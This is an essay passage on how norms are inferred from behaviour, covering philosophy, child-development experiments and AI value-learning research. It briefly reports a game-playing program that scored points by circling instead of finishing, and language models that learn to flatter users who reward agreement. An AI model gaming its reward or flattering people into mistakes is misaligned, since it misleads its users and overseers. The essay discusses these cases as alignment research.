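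Kripke's solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, was to look beyond the individual. People say that a child means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with theirs in enough cases, and they correct her when her answers don't. Following a rule then depends on belonging to a practice, which suits a social account. But this makes it hard to see how everyone in the practice could be getting its rule wrong.

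### Regularities and mistakes

Regularism is the view that a norm is simply a regularity in behaviour. The American philosopher Robert Brandom rejected it in *Making It Explicit* (1994). According to *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), the usual reason for rejecting it is the gerrymandering objection, which is that any finite series of actions is consistent with infinitely many norms. The name comes from the practice of drawing contorted electoral districts to take in chosen voters.

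The objection matters most for mistakes. Suppose every child waits in line all week, except for one boy who pushes in on Friday. His behaviour breaks the pattern "everyone waits" but fits the pattern "everyone waits, except that boy on Friday". If norms were only regularities, there would be no reason to judge him by the first pattern rather than the second, and he could not have done anything wrong.

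A sign by the gate that reads "No pushing in" does not settle whether a girl may let her friend in ahead of her. A second sign could settle that, but somebody would have to interpret it too. Brandom concluded that explicit rules rest on norms that are implicit in what people do, above all in how they treat one another's acts as correct or incorrect. So the anthropologist should also record how the children respond to each other.

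### Correction, excuses and expectations

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described how an observer can tell a social rule from a habit in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Men in a certain church take off their hats, and a family in the same town has roast chicken every Sunday. Nobody minds if the family has fish one week, but if a man keeps his hat on, the others criticize him, think the criticism is justified, and say that he "ought" to have taken it off. At least some of them treat removing hats as a standard for everyone, including themselves. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view.

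He contrasted it with that of an observer who watches a traffic light and notes that cars will probably stop when it turns red. The observer treats the red light as a sign that cars will stop, much as dark clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a reason to stop. The observer may predict the traffic extremely well and still leave out that the drivers are following a rule.

Excuses are especially good evidence of norms. A boy who has barged past a girl may say that he tripped, or that he thought she had finished. Either way, he grants that barging past people is wrong and denies only that he is to blame this time. Nobody makes excuses for climbing a ladder slowly, because no rule forbids it. The reasons children give also help the anthropologist work out which rule they are following. "She was here first" and "She's bigger than you" would both explain why the boy had to step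 back, but they imply different rules about who goes next. If the others let a boy on crutches go ahead because it hurts him to stand, the anthropologist learns something about the line's purpose.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri offers a stricter test in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She says a social norm exists in a group when enough members know that a rule applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it on condition that they have two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough other people follow the rule. The normative expectation is that enough other people think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't.

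People open umbrellas in the rain regardless of what they expect others to do or approve of. They drive on the left if they expect others to, and would do so even if nobody disapproved of driving on the right, because they want to avoid a crash. A girl follows a social norm, in Bicchieri's sense, if she waits her turn at the slide because the other children wait and would object if she didn't. If she would wait even when everyone else pushed in and nobody cared, she may be acting on a moral conviction, but Bicchieri would not count this as following a social norm.

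This makes the anthropologist's task harder, because she cannot tell from a week of orderly lines whether a child would still wait if the others stopped, and so whether the child's preference is conditional. She would have to ask the children or change their expectations. She may also find a norm that hardly anyone likes. Every pupil in a class may privately think it silly to mock children who work hard, but join in because he supposes that the others approve. She would be right to infer that the class has this norm, but not that its members value it.

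Correction, blame and excuses are behaviour too, so they also fit many different rules, as Mikhail argued about the praise and scolding children receive. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* presses this point against Brandom, who has to identify the attitude of treating an act as incorrect without secretly relying on what the attitude is about. No list of behaviours seems enough to do that. The anthropologist must already understand the person frowning to tell that the frown is about the boy pushing in and not about his muddy shoes. In practice she does, because people frowned at her when she was small. That is probably enough for her to find the norm, but it means she is not working from behaviour alone.

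### From "is" to "ought"

Suppose the anthropologist succeeds and writes that these children think it wrong to push in. David Hume complained in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that moralists pass from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining how. Most philosophers since have concluded from this that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. The anthropologist has not broken this rule, because she has only stated a fact about what the children think. She would need something more to conclude that pushing in *is* wrong. Another year of notes would make her surer of what the children think, but no closer to that conclusion.

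In 1964 the American philosopher John Searle claimed to have crossed the gap. His argument, in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, runs as follows:

1. Jones said, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. So Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. So Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
5. So Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

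Searle added conditions, such as that Jones was not acting in a play and that nothing has since cancelled the promise, but he thought none of them was a moral premise. Promising is an institution, and its rules make certain words count as taking on an obligation, just as the rules of baseball make certain events count as an out. On Searle's view, someone who says that Jones promised but took on no obligation has not understood what a promise is.

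That same year, R. M. Hare replied that Searle's account of the institution of promising assumed a moral principle. We can infer Jones's obligation from his words only if we accept that people who say such words in such conditions ought to do what they said. An anthropologist can report that a tribe accepts this principle without accepting it herself.

Searle's form of argument also applies to the code of duelling. Suppose one gentleman calls another a liar in front of witnesses. The code counts this as an insult, and an insulted gentleman is obliged to issue a challenge, so he ought to issue one. Each step is as good as Searle's, and anyone who denies that the man has an obligation of honour has misunderstood the code. But the argument establishes only what he ought to do *according to the code*. Searle's defenders can rightly say that promising is a much better institution than duelling,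 but they would then be using a further premise about which institutions are worth having.

Searle's argument shows that an outsider can work out what the members of a practice ought to do by their own standards, even in cases none of them has met. To do this, she must already know the rules of the practice and a few plain facts.

### The size principle

A Bayesian learner starts with an estimate of how likely each possible rule is, then adjusts it according to how well the rule predicts what she sees. If the evidence is twice as probable under one rule as under another, the odds in favor of the first rule over the second double. Psychologists have used this framework to explain how children can choose one rule from the many that fit the evidence.

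It matters which rule is smaller because of the size principle. When several hypotheses fit the evidence and some are contained in others, each further example favours the smallest more strongly. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates this with a friend who owns dice with between six and ten sides. She picks one at random and rolls it twelve times without saying which it is, and every roll is below six. Any of the dice could have produced this result, but the six-sided die makes it about 459 times as probable as the ten-sided die does.

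Suppose a playground has one of two possible rules. A narrow rule, "don't attack other children", forbids four kinds of act: hitting, kicking, biting and shoving. A broad rule, "don't be rowdy", forbids those four and eight more: shouting, running, throwing sand, splashing, banging on the ladder, climbing up the slide, jumping off the swings and standing on the seesaw. A newcomer initially gives the narrow rule a probability of one quarter and the broad rule three quarters. She then sees adults correct a hit, a bite and a shove.

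What she should conclude depends on how these examples reached her. Suppose they come at random from the acts that the rule forbids, as they might if an adult were picking out typical offences to teach her. Under the narrow rule, each kind of act had a 1 in 4 chance of being the example. Under the broad rule it had a 1 in 12 chance. So each example is three times as probable under the narrow rule, and after *n* examples the odds in its favour are

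(1/3) × (12/4)ⁿ.

With three examples, that is 27/3, or 9 to 1.

Suppose instead that adults correct whatever children happen to do that breaks the rule. One child hits, another bites and a third shoves. Both rules predict that adults would correct all three acts, so the corrections are not evidence for one rule over the other.

| Corrected acts seen | Narrow rule, if examples come from what the rule forbids | Narrow rule, if they do not |
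|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% (1 to 3) | 25% |
| 1 | 50% (1 to 1) | 25% |
| 2 | 75% (3 to 1) | 25% |
| 3 | 90% (9 to 1) | 25% |

A newcomer who only watches can still learn from what the adults don't correct. If they corrected every breach, one uncorrected shout would refute the broad rule. If they correct only half of all breaches, each uncorrected shout doubles the odds in favor of the narrow rule, and five bring the odds to about 11 to 1. To learn this way, she has to notice and remember the shouts that nobody corrected.

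She can also go wrong by counting kinds of act when some are much more common than others. Suppose her examples do come from forbidden acts, but attacks make up nine tenths of the rowdiness on this playground. Three corrected attacks are then likely under either rule, so they raise the probability of the narrow rule only from 25 to about 31 percent.

A further difficulty, which goes back to Kripke, is that the size principle helps a learner choose among sensible rules but not work out which rules are sensible. The smallest rule that fits her evidence forbids hitting, biting and shoving but allows kicking. After three examples, the size principle favours this rule over the one against all four attacks by more than 2 to 1, so she will reject it only if she thought it unlikely from the start. Likewise, "no attacks until next Tuesday" predicts everything she has seen as well as "no attacks" does.

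### What rules do people infer?

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), by the philosopher Shaun Nichols and four colleagues, uses the size principle to explain why people distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. Mikhail thought such distinctions came from an inborn moral grammar, but Nichols and his colleagues thought children could learn them. A rule against *causing* an outcome covers fewer cases than a rule against causing it or letting it happen. If every example of wrongdoing a child encounters involves someone causing the outcome, she should infer the narrower rule.

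The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes an experiment in which adults saw examples of people breaking made-up rules and then judged new cases. When the examples showed people causing an outcome, participants thought that similar actions broke the rule, but not that failing to prevent the outcome did. They applied the rule to omissions only when the examples included omissions.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants in the earlier work needed only one example of someone intentionally causing the outcome to infer that the rule was about actions. This fits the theory less neatly than it seems to, because a single example should not change a Bayesian learner's beliefs very much. If there are about as many ways of allowing an outcome as of causing it, one example of causing it only doubles the odds that the rule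 is about actions. The participants must therefore have expected such a rule before they saw any examples.

This expectation could be inborn, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that it is an *overhypothesis*, a belief about what rules are generally like, which people form because most of the rules they have learned were about actions. Similarly, a person who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one colour in each will expect a new bag to be all blue after drawing one blue marble. If Ayars and Nichols are right, people who have just learned several rules against *allowing* things should be more likely to interpret the next rule that way. Such a result would show that experience can change the expectation, but not that experience created it.

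How well this explains children depends on the examples they get. May mentions that Nichols found support in recorded conversations, in which adults mostly tell children what to do or not to do. But adults may say "Don't push!" more often than "You should have caught him!" because pushing is easier to notice. In that case, the lack of corrected omissions is weaker evidence about the rule than the size principle implies, just as three corrected attacks prove little on a playground where attacks are common. People make a related assumption when they infer what nobody has told them. A sign that says only "No diving" suggests that swimming is allowed, because whoever put it up would presumably have mentioned swimming if that were also forbidden. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues study how adults and children use such principles when the rules they know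 do not cover a case. These inferences are reasonable only if the teacher chose informative examples.

May also objects that many everyday wrongs are omissions or careless side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays, so a theory of moral learning has to explain broad rules as fully as narrow ones. He adds that rules have exceptions nobody spells out. He thinks people learn that white lies are acceptable partly by seeing that nobody punishes them and by finding that they don't hurt much.

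His most important objection is that the learner in Nichols's theory relies on what parents or society count as a violation, which may be a poor guide to ethics. *Learning social rules* makes a similar objection. It may be rational to learn whatever rule the examples support, but someone who learns a rule this way may not know what it is for, and so could not tell whether it fails to serve its purpose. Nichols can accept this, since inferring a rule rationally doesn't make the rule a good one, but it limits what we can conclude about morality from the word "rational" in his title.

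### Who does the rule apply to?

A learner also has to work out who a rule applies to. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people use the size principle to work this out. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, divided into "Hibbles" and "Glerks". About 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers from one group were picked out, each with the words "This is against the rule." They judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking the rule too.

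If Glerks make up only a fifth of the island and all four offenders are Glerks, the rule seems to apply only to Glerks. If Glerks make up four fifths of the island, four Glerk offenders are unsurprising even if the rule covers everyone. The adults' answers changed in this direction. They extended the rule to the other group 28 percent of the time when the offenders' group made up a fifth of the population, 39 percent when it made up half, and 48 percent when it made up four fifths.

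The theory predicts the direction of the effect much better than its size. When Glerks were a fifth of the island, a learner who began with even odds and assumed the four offenders were a random sample of rule-breakers should have reached odds of 625 to 1 for a Glerks-only rule. But participants limited the rule to the sampled group in only 54 percent of the trials that Partington and colleagues could interpret. Their own analysis also showed that participants inferred inclusive rules more often than an unbiased Bayesian learner would. People may expect rules to apply to everyone unless they have strong evidence otherwise, or participants may have doubted that the examples were random.

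The same experiment with 120 children found that seven- and eight-year-olds took account of the proportions, whereas five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everybody. This counts against the idea that children automatically assume that a group's rules apply only to its members. It seems at odds with the finding that three-year-olds enforced a game's rules only on members of their own group. However, those three-year-olds knew which group they belonged to, while the children in this experiment were not Hibbles themselves.

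In all these experiments, someone labels the violations. Partington and colleagues note that adults rarely explain moral rules to young children in conversation, and mostly instruct them by saying "no!" or "don't!" A child who hears this can at least tell that she has come up against a rule, while a learner who gets no such signal must first decide whether there is one.

### One action, one norm

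Three-year-olds seem to infer norms very quickly from what people do. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, found that children treat some new actions as things one can do rightly or wrongly, even if no adult says so. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, then removed almost every other hint of a rule.

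In the first of two experiments, 48 three-year-olds saw an adult take some objects out of her bag and do something pointless with them, such as dragging one object along with a hooked stick. For a third of the children, the adult made eye contact, said "Look!" and did it on purpose. Another third happened to see a stranger at the next table do it on purpose. The rest saw the stranger do it by accident and say "Oops!" A puppet that had been asleep then moved the object in a different way, with much the same result. Each child saw four such scenes.

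The second experiment, with another 48 children, used rubbish. An adult found the objects on the child's chair, dropped them into a trash bag, and said after the warm-up games that she had nothing else to show. She or the stranger then took the objects back out, laughed at them, and acted as before.

The average number of scenes, out of four, in which children protested was:

| | Adult shows the child | Stranger acts on purpose | Stranger acts by accident |
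|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from a bag | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Rubbish | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

In both experiments, children protested significantly more after intentional actions than after accidents, and it made no clear difference whether the adult had addressed them. Schmidt and colleagues call the children "promiscuous normativists", because they find norms where none exist.

The difference between intention and accident is the most convincing part of this. A warm-up game had encouraged children to correct the puppet's mistakes, but all of them had played it, so it cannot explain why they let the puppet off when the action they had seen was an accident. The evidence that children inferred a *norm* is weaker. Schmidt and colleagues counted it as protest if a child said "You should not do it this way!", but also if she gave an order, told the adult that the puppet was doing it differently,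 or simply showed the puppet what she had seen. A child who only showed the puppet the action may have wanted to share a trick that it had slept through, and she would have had no trick to share if the action was an accident.

Even a child who disapproves may be reacting to unusual behavior in general rather than to a broken norm. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites evidence that children and adults also disapprove of animals that behave in ways unusual for their kind, though no one thinks the animals have agreed to any rules. Children also let the puppet's version pass without protest in most scenes, even when the adult addressed them directly. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some were shy. They also accept that children cannot treat every intentional action as a norm, and think the effect depends on the action having no obvious purpose. If a woman hooks a ball out from under a bench,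 a child can see that she wants the ball. If she drags a piece of bark across a table for no obvious reason, the child may conclude that this is how people do it.

That conclusion is often sensible. Most of the odd things a three-year-old sees adults do, such as clinking glasses or shaking hands, are customs, so she has reason to expect that the next odd thing she sees is one too. Children apply similar standards to rules they have made up themselves. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026) found that children protested when a newcomer broke such a rule, and that the extent to which they had created it together did not seem to matter. One would expect it to matter if Piaget was right that children feel bound by rules because they are agreed between equals.

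Schmidt and colleagues write that the children leap from "is" to "ought", which Hume said nobody should do. Whether they make this leap depends on what they conclude. A child may conclude that people here do it this way and mind if you don't. This is a factual conclusion drawn from very little evidence, and she could find out that she is mistaken. But if she thinks the puppet is therefore wrong to do it differently, she is treating the custom as a reason in itself, and no discovery about what people do would show that she was entitled to. Three-year-olds probably do not separate these thoughts, and "It doesn't go like that!" would express either.

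## Can machines learn values from social practice?

Suppose a camera and a computer replace the anthropologist at the playground. She could tell that a frown was about pushing in because people had frowned at her when she was small. The computer has no such experience, so its makers have to decide what to build in instead.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which awards points for outcomes, and the machine finds by trial and error which behaviour earns the most points. Reward functions are easy to get wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a boat-racing game in which a program got a high score by crashing round in circles without ever finishing the course. *Inverse* reinforcement learning is meant to avoid this problem by having the machine watch how people behave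 and infer the goals that their behaviour would serve.

The first methods, from around 2000, looked for goals that would make the observed behaviour the best choice. Since 2008, researchers have more often assumed that people are "noisily rational", meaning they usually do what they value most but sometimes err at random. In the standard version, the probability of an act is proportional to *e* raised to its value. If the girl at the slide waits 19 times for every time she pushes in, the machine infers that waiting is worth about 2.94 points more to her than pushing in, because *e* to the power 2.94 is about 19.

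This works for random slips, but not when somebody makes the same mistake every time. A man may mean to read each evening but end up looking at his phone. The machine will infer that he prefers the phone, and each further evening will strengthen that inference. To avoid this error, it has to infer both what he values and how he gets from his values to his actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part his *planner*.

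### The man who always lets others go first

Imagine a man who lets others go first at every door and bus stop. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any behaviour has at least three explanations, which in his case are:

| Explanation | Value of yielding | Value of going first | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| He values yielding and acts rationally. | 1 | 0 | He picks the act with the higher value. |
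| He hates yielding and always defeats himself. | −1 | 0 | He picks the act with the lower value. |
| He has a fixed habit. | 0 | 0 | He yields, whatever he values. |

If a machine acting for him relied on the first explanation, it would hold doors for strangers. If it relied on the second, it would push to the front on his behalf, and if it relied on the third, it would have no reason to do either. Watching him for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what he would do in every situation.

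The machine can't just choose a safe plan, either. Suppose the best plan scores 10 by one set of values, the worst scores 0, and the machine's plan scores 7. The machine's plan falls short by 3. If the man's real values are the exact reverse, the worst plan becomes the best, and the machine's plan falls short by 7. The two shortfalls always add up to 10, so one must be at least 5. Whatever plan the machine chooses, some set of values fits the man's behaviour and makes that plan at least half as bad as the worst possible plan.

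The usual remedy is to prefer simple hypotheses, as the anthropologist did when she chose "wait your turn" over a rule with an exception for long lines. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Any such program has to generate everything the man does. Adding that he values whatever he does, or that he does it out of habit, takes very little extra code, and the self-defeating explanation needs only two minus signs.

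A realistic explanation of a person would be longer, because it would have to describe that person's particular weaknesses. In one experiment they cite, for example, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the wrong explanations.

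Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but label it a conjecture. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language that expresses the true explanation in a single character. The result about reversed values is more secure, because adding two minus signs barely lengthens the explanation in any ordinary language.

They describe their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". That seems a stretch, because the man's desires are facts about him, and knowing them would not settle what anyone ought to do. The result is better understood as a severe case of underdetermination.

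### What would rule out the strange explanations?

Besides yielding, the man says "after you", scowls when someone barges past an old woman, and apologizes if he goes first by mistake. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* defines normativity by compliance, enforcement and commentary, and a machine that recorded only who went through the door first would miss the enforcement and commentary. It could also learn from his reasons. If he says he yields because other people are in a hurry, he should stop yielding when everyone behind him is waiting for him to get on the bus, but if yielding is only a habit, he will probably keep doing it.

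But scowls and reasons are behaviour too. Saying "after you" could be part of a fixed habit, and if a man always acts against his own aims, his explanations could work against them too. The extra evidence helps only if the machine also assumes something about human psychology, such as that scowls usually express displeasure and that people's explanations usually have something to do with their motives.

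Fairly modest assumptions can rule out some explanations of a person's behavior. Suppose the machine assumes that people like to eat when they are hungry, and that a man pursues his goals in much the same way at lunch as at a bus stop. If he eats when he is hungry, the machine can reject the explanation that he always acts against his own goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann would accept this reply. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree in these judgments, which would be impossible without shared assumptions beyond observation and a preference for simple explanations. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a machine would need only a few. A child is also the same kind of creature as the people she watches, so she can attribute experiences like her own to them, as Baldwin described. Engineers have to give a machine some substitute for this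 likeness.

### Learning altruism from a cooking game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, proposed that machines could learn a community's values by inverse reinforcement learning, much as children learn the values of the culture they grow up in. They used the video game Overcooked, in which players try to cook and deliver as much onion soup as possible. In their version, as the University of Washington (2025) describes it, one player has further to travel to make the soup, and the other can help by giving away onions. The researchers compared two groups of American adults, one identifying as white and the other as Latino. A separate AI agent learned from how each group played.

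A simplified case shows how giving away onions can reveal a value. Suppose a player counts each of her own soups as 1 and each of the other player's as *w*. If she gives up two soups so that the other can make four, *w* must be at least one half. If she refuses to give up three soups for the other's four, *w* must be below three quarters. An agent that learns *w*, rather than only learning to hand over onions, can apply it outside the kitchen. According to *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn*, a news item from the university's Institute for Learning & Brain Sciences (I-LABS), each agent learned its group's degree of altruism and could apply it to a new scenario.

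The news item compares this with how parents teach. Andrew Meltzoff, one of the researchers, says parents model sharing and caring in general rather than only drilling a child in a task. Earlier work at the institute found that 19-month-olds from Latino and Asian households were more likely to act altruistically than those from other cultures.

The experiment shows that a machine can learn a difference between groups that nobody described to it. It is less clear that the machine has learned a moral value. A player may give away onions because she thinks it right, because she likes to seem generous, or because she is bored with making soup, and *w* would be the same in each case. The group's behaviour may also fall short of its own standard. The youngest children in the sticker experiment gave away far less than others of their age said they ought to. A machine trained only on the giving would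 have learned to give little, with no evidence that the children thought this was wrong.

### Separating what people want from what they may do

A machine could avoid part of this problem by treating desires and norms as separate things to infer. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes simulated agents that do this. They act in a Markov game, a model in which several agents share a world and what happens next depends on the current situation and all their actions. Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own desires, but that most of them also comply with a shared set of norms. It infers what the norms are from when others follow them and when they break them.

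For example, suppose that hungry agents walk past ripe fruit 10 percent of the time if no rule forbids picking it, and 90 percent of the time if one does. A newcomer initially thinks the odds are 9 to 1 against such a rule. After it sees one hungry agent walk past the fruit, the odds are even, and after a second they are 9 to 1 in favour. Seeing an agent that had just eaten walk past would not have changed the odds, so the newcomer has to know roughly what the others want before it can tell where a norm is restraining them.

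Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that newcomers could learn an existing group's norms in this way. They also found that groups could converge on shared norms even when their members began with different beliefs about them. Agents who expect one another to follow a rule tend to follow it, which gives the next newcomer clearer evidence of the rule.

The method depends heavily on the assumption that a shared set of norms exists. This is reasonable for a playground, and three-year-olds seem to assume something similar when they see an adult do something odd. But the assumption could also lead agents to create a norm where none existed. If a few of them happened to leave the fruit alone, the rest might infer a prohibition and obey it, and soon everyone would go hungry although there was plenty of fruit. The method has no step for checking whether a rule is useful.

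### Do language models know what is appropriate?

Large language models learn mostly from text, which contains many descriptions of people's conduct and comments on it. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested how well these models predict American judgments of ordinary behaviour. They combined 37 acts, such as laughing, cursing and reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a church, to make 555 scenarios. By coincidence, 555 Americans took part. Each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario got about 40 ratings.

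Strimling and colleagues then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average American rating of each scenario, and averaged its answers. These estimates accounted for 89 percent of the variance in the human averages and were closer to those averages than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. Participants could give only whole numbers, but when the researchers rounded the model's estimates to match, they were still closer than the ratings of 553 participants. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than 98.7 percent of the participants, GPT-5 than 97.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0 percent. Companies have since released stronger models.

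The comparison with individuals is not quite fair, because the model had to predict the average rating while the participants gave their own. A woman who thinks nobody should ever curse may know that most people tolerate it in a bar, but her own rating will still count as an error. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate how appropriate something is, they are mostly estimating a shared standard, not reporting a personal taste. That is probably true of reading in church and less true of kissing at the movies. A better test would ask people to predict the average too, and pay them for accuracy.

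GPT-4.5 mistakenly rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.02, while people rated it 7.72. It rated reading in church 2.73, compared with people's 6.43. These low ratings might fit waving in an empty room or reading a novel in the pew, but churchgoers would think of a prayer book. Different models' errors were correlated, so asking several models would not necessarily correct such mistakes.

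Still, the study is strong evidence that a system can learn to predict a society's everyday norms without taking part in its practices. This counts against theories that make a body and a social life necessary for knowing what is appropriate. It does little to weaken social accounts of the moral sense, since they explain how people come to be motivated by norms as well as how they know them.

### Preferences or institutions?

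AI developers usually want their systems to act on human values, a goal they call alignment. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with values, chosen mainly from highly cited work between 2016 and 2024. Most of the papers did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. In the most common training method, people compare two answers from a system, and developers train it to produce the kind people prefer.

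Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, thinks this starts from a mistaken picture of human beings. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argues that people use institutions to coordinate on shared judgments about what is acceptable, rather than carrying finished values in their heads for engineers to extract. She uses "institutions" broadly, to include courts and legislatures but also an argument among colleagues about who left the milk out.

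Giving a machine a list of a society's norms would be a mistake, because the list would be incomplete and soon out of date. Hadfield wants machines to be *normatively competent*, meaning able to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what it accepts, as she thinks any human could. For the same reason, she objects to training a system on a written constitution. Phrases such as "due process" settle very little until somebody decides who may bring a case, what counts as evidence, and how judges resolve their disagreements.

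Hadfield also thinks a newcomer can learn more from what a group punishes than from whether people comply, which is the focus of most models of norms, because punishment keeps the system going. Her laboratory is testing whether AI agents learn a group's rules better if they pay special attention to what others punish. One test uses "silly rules", which have arbitrary content and no direct effect on anyone's welfare. A machine could guess that a group has a rule about sharing food, because such a rule is useful, but it could find out about a silly rule only by observing the group. The abstract for *Alignment is social*, a version of her talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, also proposes training models to justify their behaviour in social debate and using juries to oversee what they do.

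Hadfield is surely right that a fixed list would fail, and her emphasis on correction fits what the studies of children found. But a machine that predicts punishment perfectly may learn norms that nobody values, like the pupils' norm of mocking hard workers, and it would learn unjust rules as readily as just ones.

Another difficulty is that human norms rest on unstated assumptions about human limits. A town may let residents write to the council as often as they like because hardly anyone writes more than twice a year. A machine that sent ten thousand letters in an afternoon would break no rule that anyone had enforced. The machine would have to understand the purpose of the permission to see what was wrong with this.

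### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) try to represent what norms and values are for. They object that preferences mix values with everything else that affects a choice. If someone puts her career before her family, a record of her choices looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her parents. If she scrolls through social media for hours, the record suggests that she wants to.

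Preferences also leave out reasons. Two groups may disagree about free speech because one thinks it helps people find the truth and the other worries about the dignity of those it harms. They could argue about these reasons and might persuade each other. A preference ranking shows only that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and the other ranks it below, as if they preferred different flavors of ice cream. Edelman and colleagues add that such a ranking would make a society's rejection of slavery look like an arbitrary change of taste.

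They argue that writing values down as text doesn't solve the problem, because a text can contain slogans as easily as values and doesn't show how to apply a value to a new case. They propose "thick models of value", which would restrict what can count as a value and record how values support one another. The term comes from philosophy, where "cruel" and "loyal" are thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate an act. If a user asked for health advice, a system with such a model might find out that she cares about having the energy to enjoy life, and would not simply try to make her live as long as possible.

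This is a better account of what people mean by values, but somebody still has to decide what to exclude. Edelman and colleagues want to distinguish love and responsibility from fads and addictions, and most people would recognize that distinction in easy cases. In hard cases, such as a monk's fasting or an athlete's training, people disagree about whether the behavior reflects a value or a compulsion. Edelman and colleagues can fairly answer that researchers who use preference-based methods make such judgments too, without admitting it, when they choose which comparisons to ask people about. Edelman and colleagues also concede that their own approach is still mostly theoretical.

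### What people do and what they aspire to

The proposals so far differ on how to find people's values, but they would all have machines learn the values people actually have. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, think this is the wrong target. In their view, even coherent preferences that a whole community shares can ruin that community. Where people treat bribery as normal, a system that learned the local norms would help its users pay bribes.

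They propose a minimum standard that no local norm could override. The system's objective would be competence, meaning solving the user's actual problem, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Beyond this minimum, it could adapt to local language and conventions and to the many legitimate ways of weighing values against each other.

Treating honesty as a constraint matters because a system that aimed only at good results would often have a reason to lie. For example, a patient who is overconfident about a treatment may be more likely to keep taking it. Kazeev and Phan would let the system choose its emphasis, as an honest doctor does, but would not let it invent a success rate. They are more flexible about sales, where the system may draft a persuasive pitch but not fabricate a testimonial.

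Their best evidence concerns flattery. People say they want accurate and honest answers but tend to reward agreement, so systems trained on their approval learn to agree even when the person is wrong. Children show a similar gap between what they say about sharing and how many stickers they give away. In the case of flattery, it seems right to go by what people say they want, since hardly anyone would defend being flattered into a mistake.

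The argument is harder to apply beyond such cases, because people can have bad aspirations as well as bad habits. A duellist who loses his nerve falls short of his aspiration and is a better man for it. Kazeev and Phan can exclude duelling because it is illegal, but then they are relying on the law rather than on the duellist's aspiration, and the law is not always a good guide either. They reply that they mean predictable and impartial rules, not every statute. That helps against bribery, but less against an unjust law that officials apply impartially. Hadfield would presumably add that people need institutions to decide what honesty and lawfulness require in a disputed case.

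### When the learner changes the norm

An anthropologist who sits quietly beside the slide may not affect the children much. But suppose every child had an assistant that had learned how the child thought the line should work and advised them accordingly. When the boy on crutches arrived, the assistants would remind the children that they had always kept a strict line. Children who might have changed their minds that afternoon might then take longer to do so.

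Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled this process mathematically. They represent each person's values as a point in space and the best values for current conditions as another point, which drifts as conditions change. At each step, the person learns from experience and moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the best point. The assistant moves its picture of the person a fraction λ (lambda) of the way towards the person's present values. The assistant also influences the person, who moves a fraction α (alpha) of the way towards its picture. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", although it measures how strongly the assistant pulls the person.

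For one person and one assistant, the result follows in a few steps:

1. If conditions drift at a steady speed *v*, the assistant's picture ends up trailing the person by *v*/λ.
2. The assistant therefore pulls the person back by α*v*/λ at each step.
3. To keep pace with the drift, the person has to learn enough to cover both *v* and this backward pull.
4. The further the person has fallen behind, the more they learn at each step, so they settle at a distance of (*v* + α*v*/λ)/*w* behind the best point.

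With the default drift of 0.002 per step and a learning rate *w* of 0.05, the formula gives these distances:

| Assistant's pull (α) | How fast it updates its picture (λ) | How far behind the person stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any speed | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

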